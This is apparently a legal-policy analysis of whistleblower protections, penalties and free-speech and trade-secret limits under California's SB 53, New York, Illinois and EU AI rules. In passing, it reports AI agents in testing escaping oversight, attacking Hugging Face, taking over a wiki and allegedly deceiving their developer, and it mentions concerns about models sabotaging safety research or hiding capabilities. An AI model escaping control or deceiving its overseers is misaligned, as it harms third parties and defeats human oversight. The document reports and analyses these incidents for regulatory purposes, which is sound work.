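An employee who reports a risk to the authorities may be fired, and most American whistleblower laws protect only employees who report a violation of the law. California's general statute has this limit, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI. Poor monitoring of a model during tests, for example, may be dangerous without being illegal. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of public dangers, but it applies only to government employees (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

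SB 53 makes some safety failures illegal, so any employee can now tell a government agency that a large developer has broken its own safety framework. If OpenAI's framework had promised close monitoring during tests, the two employees could have reported a violation. SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger that breaks no law.

| | SB 53 (California) | Illinois Act and amended Whistleblower Act (from 2027) | EU whistleblower directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) |
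|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | All for violations; only "covered employees" for dangers that break no law | All | All, including former staff | All who work on AI |
| Contractors and outside evaluators | Only if they legally count as employees | Only if they legally count as employees | Yes, if they work for the company under contract | A later version adds contractors |
| What they may disclose | Violations of law; specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk | Violations of law; any substantial and specific danger to employees or the public | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to health, safety or national security |
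| To whom | State or federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate | Authorities, superiors and, in some cases, a supervisor at an organization under contract | The company's reporting channel, national authorities or the AI Office; the public in limited cases | The government or a superior |
| Remedy | Lawsuit for damages and legal fees; court orders; state fine of up to $10,000 | Lawsuit under the Whistleblower Act | Set by national law; the employer must prove it had other reasons | Reinstatement, back pay and damages |
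| Confidentiality agreements | Cannot block protected disclosures | Cannot block protected disclosures | Cannot waive the protection | Could not waive the protection |

### Who can speak in California

SB 53 defines a covered employee as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI notes that this could include everyone who works on information security, or only the few safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. An employee deciding whether to disclose a risk would have to guess which reading a court will adopt.

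Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections before they passed the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Some summaries, including the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, still list them as protected. Developers often hire contractors to attack their models in tests or evaluate the models' safety. An outside evaluator who reports a client to the state can lose the contract and has no claim under SB 53.

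The law also limits which dangers an employee can report. An accident that a covered employee expects to kill 49 people falls below the catastrophic threshold. The law covers cyberattacks only if they happen without meaningful human oversight, so the danger that a model could help a criminal carry out a cyberattack that kills hundreds probably does not qualify. LawAI points out that New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, covers a serious danger to even one person.

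SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, excluding any officer or director accused in a report. Because few people may know the facts in a report, the company could often work out who wrote it, and SB 53 does not expressly forbid it from trying. Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but they need "reasonable cause" to claim protection from retaliation. Someone who reports an honest but poorly founded worry could therefore lose anonymity and have no protection from retaliation.

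SB 53's rules on proof are more favorable to employees. Suppose a researcher tells the Attorney General that her company skipped a test it had promised, and two weeks later the company fires her for copying internal files. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. If she does, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard, that it would have fired her over the files anyway. Evidence that it had only warned other employees who copied files would weaken its case.

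A court can order temporary relief for a dismissed employee before the trial, and must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other employees. This relief could help the employee more than the state's $10,000 fine, which is very small for a company with $500 million in revenue.

From 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymized information each year about the employee reports the office has reviewed. However, LawAI doubts that the Attorney General has a clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law. Without one, the office might be unable to respond to a warning that an employee risked their career to give.

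### Illinois and New York

Illinois copied California's rules for covered employees, but it also amended its general Whistleblower Act, which is more useful to most staff. That act already protected any employee who reported a substantial and specific danger in good faith, and it set no minimum number of deaths that the danger had to threaten. Sayidali and colleagues write that states mostly protect only reports of legal violations and name New York as the exception, but Illinois is another.

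The Illinois Act does not itself let a dismissed employee sue, so the employee would have to sue under the Whistleblower Act. The Illinois Act's civil penalties do not cover its whistleblower section, so it is unclear who could punish a developer that never set up an anonymous channel. The act also cites the wrong section when it exempts employee reports from public records requests. It refers to reports "made under Section 30", but employees make those reports under Section 20.

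New York's legislators removed whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the version awaiting the governor's signature in late 2025 no longer had them. The state's general whistleblower law reduces the effect of this removal because it covers contractors and dangers that break no law. However, employees in New York still lack the anonymous reporting channel and the yearly notice of their rights.

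### The European directive

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects only reports of breaches, but the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger would often be a breach. The directive's scope is therefore closer to that of the Illinois law than the limit to breaches suggests.

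The AI Office's online tool lets people report and answer follow-up questions anonymously. A report to the office carries the same protection as one to a national authority. The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent, and it covers relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. LawAI considers the protection of relatives relevant to the San Francisco area, where both spouses often work in AI.

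Anyone can use the tool, but member states carry out the directive through their own laws, which a researcher dismissed in California would probably struggle to invoke. SB 53 does not list foreign regulators among its permitted recipients, so an American employee who reports a danger to the AI Office may have no protection at home either. This gap is serious because the AI Office has stronger powers to investigate a model than any American authority.

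### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, which also cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the amendment gives the proposal its best chance of a vote, because Congress has to pass the defense bill.

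The proposal would protect AI employees nationwide, and the risks they disclose would not have to be catastrophic. Federal law has applied the same "substantial and specific" standard to government workers for decades, and courts have not required a catastrophe for a disclosure to be protected. The standard should still exclude vague unease about AI. An employee who could name a model, a missing safeguard and a likely harm would have a much stronger claim than one who thought the company was moving too fast.

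### Confidentiality agreements

Even an employee with a right to speak may have signed a contract that seems to forbid it. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, even though this put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

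According to the text in AGORA, SB 53 now bars a frontier developer from making or enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. A company can still forbid that employee to give the same information to a journalist. It is also unclear how far the ban helps people who have already left, because the definition of a covered employee implies current responsibility for the relevant risks and does not mention former staff.

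Federal trade-secret law also lets a person disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. An employee unsure about an agreement can therefore show the evidence to a lawyer first, though this immunity has the usual weakness of covering only suspected violations.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 it became public that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also helped investigate the attack. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

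OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). It denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out. It told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The company has not published the details. According to Constantin, OpenAI had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, which investigated the attack with METR.

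The three dispute this account. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni says the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He says he never shared its intellectual property.

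Wang says the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and that its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. They say she clicked on a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. They also deny leaking to the press and say Balesni removed sensitive details from the material he shared.

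### Whether any law protects talking to an evaluator

All three worked on safety, so they were probably covered employees under SB 53, but the law does not list METR or Redwood among the permitted recipients of reports. An employee may report to another covered employee who has authority to investigate. Outsiders do not qualify under this provision, even if the company has asked them to investigate.

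*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who said he knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organizations. He added that there probably shouldn't be one, and withheld judgment on the firings.

Illinois comes closest to protecting employees who disclose risks to an outside evaluator. Its Whistleblower Act protects some disclosures to a supervisor at an organization that has a contract with the employer, which might include an evaluator. But the clause refers to someone "who makes the employer aware of the disclosure", so it may not cover a conversation that both sides keep from the employer. From January 2027, a new clause will protect employees who disclose "any violation" of the Illinois Act in good faith. The act's clauses on dangers and on violations of law in general each specify who may receive the information,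 but the new clause does not, so a court could read it to cover disclosures to an evaluator or even a journalist. Neither the supervisor clause nor the new one is likely to help someone employed in California.

The other laws offer little protection for an employee's private conversation with an evaluator. Such a conversation does not fit any of the EU directive's channels unless the company has hired the evaluator to run its internal one. The federal bill would protect reports to the government or within the company.

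The researchers might therefore have no whistleblower claim over those conversations even if their account is correct. A California employer can generally dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid. The researchers would have a better case if they had told a superior about a violation or a catastrophic danger and could show that this contributed to their dismissal. Their letter describes discussions with senior staff about monitoring models, but does not identify such a report.

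There is a reasonable case for leaving evaluators off the list. If the law protected disclosures to them, an employee could hand trade secrets to any organization that called itself a safety group, and developers might respond by giving evaluators less access. But an evaluator may be better able than an attorney general's office to judge whether a technical warning is serious. A rule could protect disclosures only to evaluators that the developer has hired or the state has approved, and only if the employee shares no more than the warning requires. The evaluator would already owe the company confidentiality, and the employee would not have to guess whether a conversation was protected.

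Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI for clear rules on how its employees may work with outside safety organizations. Written rules would also help a company that had to dismiss someone for a real breach, because it could point to the rule the person broke.

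## Penalties and enforcement so far

An employee can report a developer to the authorities for breaking a disclosure law, but the power to sue or fine the company belongs to the attorney general in the three American states and to the European Commission in the EU.

### Who can punish a developer, and for what

| Law | Who can sue or fine | Maximum | What counts as a violation | Private lawsuits |
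|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Breaking a duty for general-purpose models; ignoring a request for information or answering it falsely; refusing access to a model; ignoring an order to fix a problem | None under the act |
| SB 53 (in force) | California Attorney General | $1 million per violation | Not publishing or sending a required document; making a false or misleading statement; not reporting a critical safety incident; breaking the company's own safety framework | Only by employees who suffer retaliation |
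| RAISE Act (from 2027) | New York Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Largely as in California | None under the act |
| Illinois Act (from 2027) | Illinois Attorney General | As in New York | Largely as in California, plus skipping the yearly audit from 2028 | None under the act |

The state penalties apply only to large frontier developers, and the sums are maximums. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that California scales its penalty to the severity of the offense. Levi and colleagues write that only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce that state's act. The law firm Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* reports that New York's act gives third parties no general right to sue. California's training-data law, AB 2013, sets no penalty, so a case under it would probably have to rely on the state's general law against unfair business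 practices.

None of the state laws specifies how to count violations. Suppose a large developer leaves its safety framework unpublished for 200 days. An attorney general could treat this as one violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million, or argue that each day was a separate violation. The first reading looks stronger in New York and Illinois, where legislators set a daily penalty of $1,000 for missing disclosure statements but no daily penalty for missing frameworks. It is also unclear whether the $3 million ceiling applies to a second breach committed before a court ruled on the first.

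Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider for giving it an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, or for refusing it access to a model, even if the provider's models are safe (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The maximum fine is the same as for breaking a safety duty. EU competition law, by contrast, caps the fine for a false answer at 1 percent of turnover and the fine for a cartel at 10 percent, so a company with a cartel to hide may find it cheaper to lie. The AI Act removes that incentive, at least on paper. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently and let it respond to preliminary findings.

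### The sums for a company with $50 billion in revenue

A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $5.7 million an hour.

| Penalty | Amount | Share of yearly revenue | Time needed to take in that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| One violation in California, or a first one in New York or Illinois | $1 million | 0.002% | 11 minutes |
| A later violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | 0.006% | 32 minutes |
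| Ten violations in New York | $28 million | 0.056% | 5 hours |
| EU maximum | $1.5 billion | 3% | 11 days |

California would have to prove 1,500 violations, each deserving the maximum, to reach the EU's figure.

Because the states chose fixed sums, the penalties take the largest share of revenue from the smallest of the large developers. For a company just above the $500 million threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of revenue, a hundred times the share in the table. The EU's €15 million alternative has a similar effect on small providers, since it exceeds 3 percent of turnover for any company with less than €500 million in sales. A start-up with €20 million in sales could in theory owe three-quarters of its annual turnover, but the Commission is unlikely to impose such a large fine because its fines must be proportionate.

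The Illinois penalty for skipping an audit is a weak deterrent in the first year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more, so a company that skipped its first audit might save as much as it paid in penalties. After that, the maximum penalty of $3 million should usually make the audit cheaper.

### Costs beyond the fine

One decision can lead to several violations. For example, a developer that skips a promised test and then claims to have followed its framework may break the law twice. By 2028, it could owe up to $2 million for the two violations in California and $4 million each in New York and Illinois. The $10 million total is 0.02 percent of revenue for the company in the table, so other consequences are a greater threat to a large developer.

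Investor lawsuits could cost the company more. In a securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic warned that the insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Companies include such warnings partly because investors can sue over a material falsehood or omission in a registration statement, generally without proving that the company meant to deceive them. If shares in a $500 billion company fell 2 percent when a false safety claim came to light, its investors would lose $10 billion. They would probably recover only part of that, and would have to show that the claim mattered to the share price.

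Bad publicity can drive away business customers and staff, though this effect is hard to measure and depends on the violation becoming public. The states keep incident reports and summaries of internal risk confidential, so a developer's customers may never hear of a problem that an attorney general settles quietly.

Under Article 93, the European Commission can also order a provider to meet its duties or reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw the model or recall it. The AI Office will usually hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. If the provider offers commitments during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Breaking those commitments is then a violation in itself.

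If the company with $50 billion in revenue earned a fifth of it in the EU, a full withdrawal would cost it about $27 million a day, and more than the maximum fine within eight weeks.

The Commission's power to order a model's withdrawal is less useful than it appears from that figure. Withdrawal could disrupt European hospitals, banks and software companies that depend on the model, and the Commission couldn't retrieve copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. Withdrawal also does little about a model that was never on the market. OpenAI could have gone on testing the research model involved in the Hugging Face attack whatever the Commission ordered. The Commission could still threaten to withdraw the company's commercial models, but it would need to connect the order to a risk or a breach involving them.

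### The Midas Project's complaint

As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have sued for a penalty under SB 53. But within six weeks of the law taking effect, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to keep them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true capabilities. The Midas Project said GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the high-risk threshold and OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before release. OpenAI rejected this reading but told Fortune (2026) that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It had said in the model's safety report that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently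 for long periods.

The dispute tests how far SB 53 can hold a company to its published promises. If a court read the framework as the Midas Project did, OpenAI would have broken the law by releasing the model. If the court accepted OpenAI's explanation, a developer could defend itself by pointing to its own vague wording. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 does not direct them to do the same with a safety framework.

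The Attorney General does not appear to have announced any decision on the complaint. The Midas Project cannot sue under SB 53, so no judge will decide what the framework required unless the state acts. Even if the state won on every point, it would probably establish only one or two violations and collect at most $2 million.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, but relied on older laws. It brought one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The complaint's caption does not cite SB 53. The state is seeking civil penalties, an injunction and an order to abate the nuisance.

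The unfair-competition claim is largely about disclosure. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) also reports the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about how unsafe its products are. The state further alleges that the company broke its own internal policies. If any of those policies were part of its published framework, the same conduct could violate SB 53, and the state could argue that this made it an "unlawful" business practice under the older unfair-competition law.

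The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of only $2,500 per violation, but a court can count many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 per violation. If a court found 100,000 violations by OpenAI, the maximum would be $250 million, far more than penalties under SB 53 could plausibly reach for the same incidents. The older law also lets a judge order the company to change its conduct, and it doesn't require the state to prove that the research model used more than 10^26 operations or that its agents deceived OpenAI.

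The nuisance claim is riskier. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares, such as a blocked road or polluted air, but the known attack hit one company, Hugging Face, for about two and a half days. California argues that any product connected to the internet could be at risk next time, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. If a judge agrees, the state could obtain an order about how OpenAI tests its models, which no disclosure law provides.

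OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Barmann. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) gives this some support, reporting testimony to Congress that many developers mainly rely on other AI systems to monitor models in testing, or on written instructions to restrain them. But a common practice can still be unreasonable, and the state's claim that OpenAI misled people depends on OpenAI's own statements. Attorney General Rob Bonta had already said in September that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

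### Other suits and demands

Private groups have also sued under the Unfair Competition Law. On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other organizations asked a court to halt further development by Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Private plaintiffs can seek an injunction under this law but not civil penalties, and they must show that they lost money or property. An advocacy group can sometimes meet that test by showing it had to divert staff and funds to deal with the conduct. Even then, a judge may hesitate to stop an industry's research before a trial.

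Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. The state accuses them of marketing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. PPC Land describes the contrast between OpenAI's public messaging and documented outcomes as central to the complaint. Florida is suing over an alleged failure to disclose danger even though it has no disclosure law for frontier developers.

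In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In their letter, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the other signatories faulted the company for not confirming that its testing environment was isolated. Any of the states could follow the letter with a subpoena.

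These cases began with public information. The Midas Project compared two documents that OpenAI had published, and the public learned of the July attack because it had a victim outside the company. The advocacy group ARI had predicted this in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), objecting that California had no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. A developer that broke its framework without leaving public evidence would have faced little risk of enforcement so far.

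### The Commission's steps short of a fine

The Commission has not announced a fine or an order under Article 93. So far it has relied on information requests and public warnings.

On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen describes this as the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. The Commission gave up nothing by issuing the warning, which may have made OpenAI and Anthropic more cooperative, but the warning will lose its effect if the Commission takes no further action.

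Regnier also criticized the quality of reporting. Asked about the German-language wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over, he said, "Incident reports are not just a tick-box." Cornelißen writes that the Commission had confirmed to Reuters that OpenAI filed a report on that episode, but Euractiv later wrote that it had not. Regnier would not say when the report arrived. Without the date, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI met its duty to report "without undue delay".

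The Commission's first fine may be for a company's response to a request for information rather than for the July attack. The Commission's power to fine began on 2 August, so OpenAI could argue that it cannot be fined for conduct that ended before then. That argument would not apply if a company refused to answer a request sent in the autumn or gave a misleading answer. The Commission could fine a company for either before resolving whether the act covers research models.

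### Whether the enforcers can do the work

California has divided the work under SB 53 among agencies with different skills. Neither the Office of Emergency Services, best known for handling wildfires and earthquakes, nor the Department of Technology can impose the law's penalty. The Attorney General's staff can sue, but they are lawyers; the complaint against OpenAI lists eight of them besides Attorney General Bonta. A confidential report can lead to a case only if someone at the emergency office recognizes a technical warning sign and alerts the lawyers.

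California's governor signed an executive order on 18 September to speed up independent oversight of AI and promote a "kill switch" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026). The Office of Emergency Services has also hired someone who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, the report on carrying out SB 53. But Singer, Bateman and colleagues list two other contributors who have since moved to Anthropic and OpenAI, so the state is competing with the companies it oversees for the same small group of specialists. Neither California agency appears to have published its staffing or budget for the law.

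New York's new office should have steadier funding, because developers' fees will cover its costs. Thirty specialists at $200,000 each would cost $6 million a year, or $1 million per company if six companies split it equally. The office is part of a department that has long supervised banks and insurers, so it can draw on people who know how to examine a company's records and controls. It will still have to find staff who understand frontier models. The Attorney General will have to bring any case over a framework or an incident report.

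The EU's AI Office, which had about 40 people working on AI safety when its powers began, can also draw on its scientific panel and outside evaluators. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, according to Cornelißen. The American states have no comparable source of technical help. The federal government's testers at CAISI have examined many of the same models, but none of the three state laws can require them to share their findings.

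## Limits set by free speech, trade secrets, security and competition law

A developer that objects to a disclosure duty can challenge the law that imposes it. In the United States, companies can invoke constitutional rights to free speech, property and freedom from unreasonable searches. They also argue that disclosure helps attackers, and that competition law discourages them from sharing safety information with rivals. The constitutional arguments do not apply to the EU's AI Act, but EU law also protects business secrets.

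### Compelled speech

The First Amendment stops the government from silencing people or forcing them to speak, and it protects companies too. A law that makes a developer publish a document dictates what the developer says, so a court will normally presume the law unconstitutional unless an exception applies.

States rely on the exception for commercial speech, which includes many factual statements about products for sale. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe the tests a court might use:

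| Test | When it applies | What the state must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates the content of speech | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law | The law falls |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | A substantial interest that the law directly advances, with no more regulation than necessary | Hard to predict |
| *Zauderer* | Purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | A reasonable link to a substantial interest, without an undue burden | The law survives |

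The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court ruled that the state could require him to disclose this, because he had little constitutional interest in withholding a fact from customers.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply the *Zauderer* test to a California law about pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion. The law required licensed clinics to post a notice about free or cheap state services, including abortion. The notice did not describe the clinics' own services, and the Court considered abortion a controversial topic. Since then, companies have been able to argue that even a factual disclosure is too controversial for *Zauderer*.

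*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) made this argument more useful to technology companies. California had required social media companies to report how they handled content such as hate speech and misinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that these reports were not commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement. The judges suggested that a state could make companies publish their existing policies, but objected that this law made them address politically charged topics in categories the state had chosen.

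Scientific disagreement, like political disagreement, can make a required warning controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the Ninth Circuit upheld a warning about cell phone radiation in 2019, but that courts have since struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. Those rulings could be a serious problem for AI safety laws, since researchers also disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

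### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

xAI is challenging AB 2013, California's training-data disclosure law, under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning.

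Bernal found that the law probably regulates commercial speech because the disclosures help people choose between AI models. A consumer might want to know, for example, whether a model was trained on certain medical data. xAI argued that California's real aim was to influence its models' opinions by exposing "biased" data. The judge replied that this language came from a labor federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute regulates what a model may say.

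The judge was inclined to see the facts that the law required developers to disclose as uncontroversial, but he hesitated to apply *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has used it mainly for misleading advertisements. He applied *Central Hudson* instead and concluded that he did not yet have enough evidence to decide whether California demanded more disclosure than it needed. He wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to win. He also doubted that the law was too vague, partly because xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its complaint.

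xAI appealed. It argued that California's only stated interest was "consumer curiosity", which the lower court had acknowledged was not enough, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). California told the Ninth Circuit that transparency served "an important governmental interest", as Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually argues for more protection of speech, supported a relaxed test for accurate product information in its brief, summarized in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). The company pressed its case before the court on 18 November, and there was no published decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

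AB 2013 therefore remains in force, but its constitutionality is undecided. A ruling that applied *Zauderer* would make most factual disclosure duties fairly safe in the western states. If the court decided that facts about training data are not commercial speech, SB 53's publication requirements would be at risk too.

### Frameworks, incident reports and confidential filings

The product facts in a transparency report, such as a model's languages and intended uses, resemble the information that AB 2013 requires. A requirement to disclose them would probably pass either test for commercial speech.

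The requirement to publish a safety framework is harder to defend. Much of a framework describes what the company already does, and the *X Corp.* judges suggested that a state may require a company to disclose that. But SB 53 also requires developers to state the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. A developer that finds such risks far-fetched could object to discussing them in terms the state has defined. California could reply that the framework concerns the developer's own product, rather than other people's speech, and that the developer sets the thresholds. This is a good reply, but a court that applied strict scrutiny might still ask why the state needed a public document when a confidential one would have informed officials just as well.

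Incident reports consist mostly of dates and events, though the developer must use some judgment to explain why an event qualifies as a critical safety incident. But companies already report workplace injuries and data breaches in much the same way, and a state has an obvious interest in knowing that a developer has lost control of a model.

A confidential summary of internal risk contains more opinion, yet it may be the safest kind of document for a state to require, because the company does not have to tell its customers anything or appear to endorse the state's views in public. Confidentiality is not a complete defense, though. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that required online services to assess the risk of children seeing harmful content and plan how to reduce it. The assessments would have gone only to the Attorney General, on request,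 but the court still applied strict scrutiny because the law made companies give opinions on what was harmful and act as censors for the state. SB 53's summaries are less exposed to this objection, since they cover only assessments that the developer has chosen to make and do not concern what users may read.

California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk raises a separate free speech problem. States can punish false claims that help sell a product, but in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment protected a man who had lied about receiving a medal. If a chief executive understated a danger in an essay on AI policy, the company could argue that the essay was political speech rather than marketing.

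### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. A trade secret loses its value once competitors know it, so a company can argue that forced publication amounts to taking it. xAI says its training data are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government. It also says California is making it share that data without compensation, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026).

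The main precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data in order to register its pesticides. Congress later let the agency publish some of the data and use them to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that the data could be property, and that whether the government had taken them depended on the law at the time Monsanto submitted them:

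- Before October 1972, the law did not promise confidentiality, so there was no taking.
- From then until September 1978, it promised to protect data that a company had marked as trade secrets, so breaking the promise could be a taking.
- After that, Monsanto knew the agency might disclose the data and submitted them anyway, in return for permission to sell its products. There was no taking.

The last part of the ruling suggests that a legislature can set disclosure terms in advance and let companies decide whether to sell on those terms. AI developers could respond that they don't need a permit to sell a model. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat the right to sell raisins as a special government benefit, and a developer could argue that the right to sell a chatbot isn't one either.

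In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to submit the ingredients of each cigarette brand, which the state could then publish. The court held that the law was an unconstitutional taking of the companies' trade secrets. California's AB 2013 is open to a similar challenge because it has no general exception for trade secrets, but the "high-level summary" of training data it requires reveals much less than an ingredient list.

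Bernal accepted that training data could be a trade secret but found that xAI had not shown its own data to be uniquely sensitive, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026). In his order, he criticized the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). This part of the ruling may not last, because xAI could give the court specific examples under seal as the case continues.

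SB 53 largely avoids conflict with trade secret protection by allowing developers to redact trade secrets. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, still objects to the duty to justify redactions, arguing in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) that developers should not have to disclose confidential information in the first place. But the duty is light, and without it readers would not know anything was missing.

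The *Monsanto* ruling also limits what California can do with the confidential reports it receives. SB 53 exempts these reports from public records requests, a promise much like the one Monsanto relied on between 1972 and 1978. If the Legislature later decided to publish reports already on file, developers could seek compensation for any trade secrets in them. The Legislature could change the rule for future reports with much less risk of such claims.

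If California gave a copy to a federal agency, that copy would be subject to federal public-records law, which exempts confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that such information counts as confidential if the company normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

In the EU, a provider cannot refuse to answer the AI Office simply because the answer contains a trade secret. The EU's trade secrets directive allows laws that require disclosure in the public interest, including to authorities. Once the Commission receives the secret, the AI Act restricts who may see it and how officials may use it.

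### Inspections without a warrant

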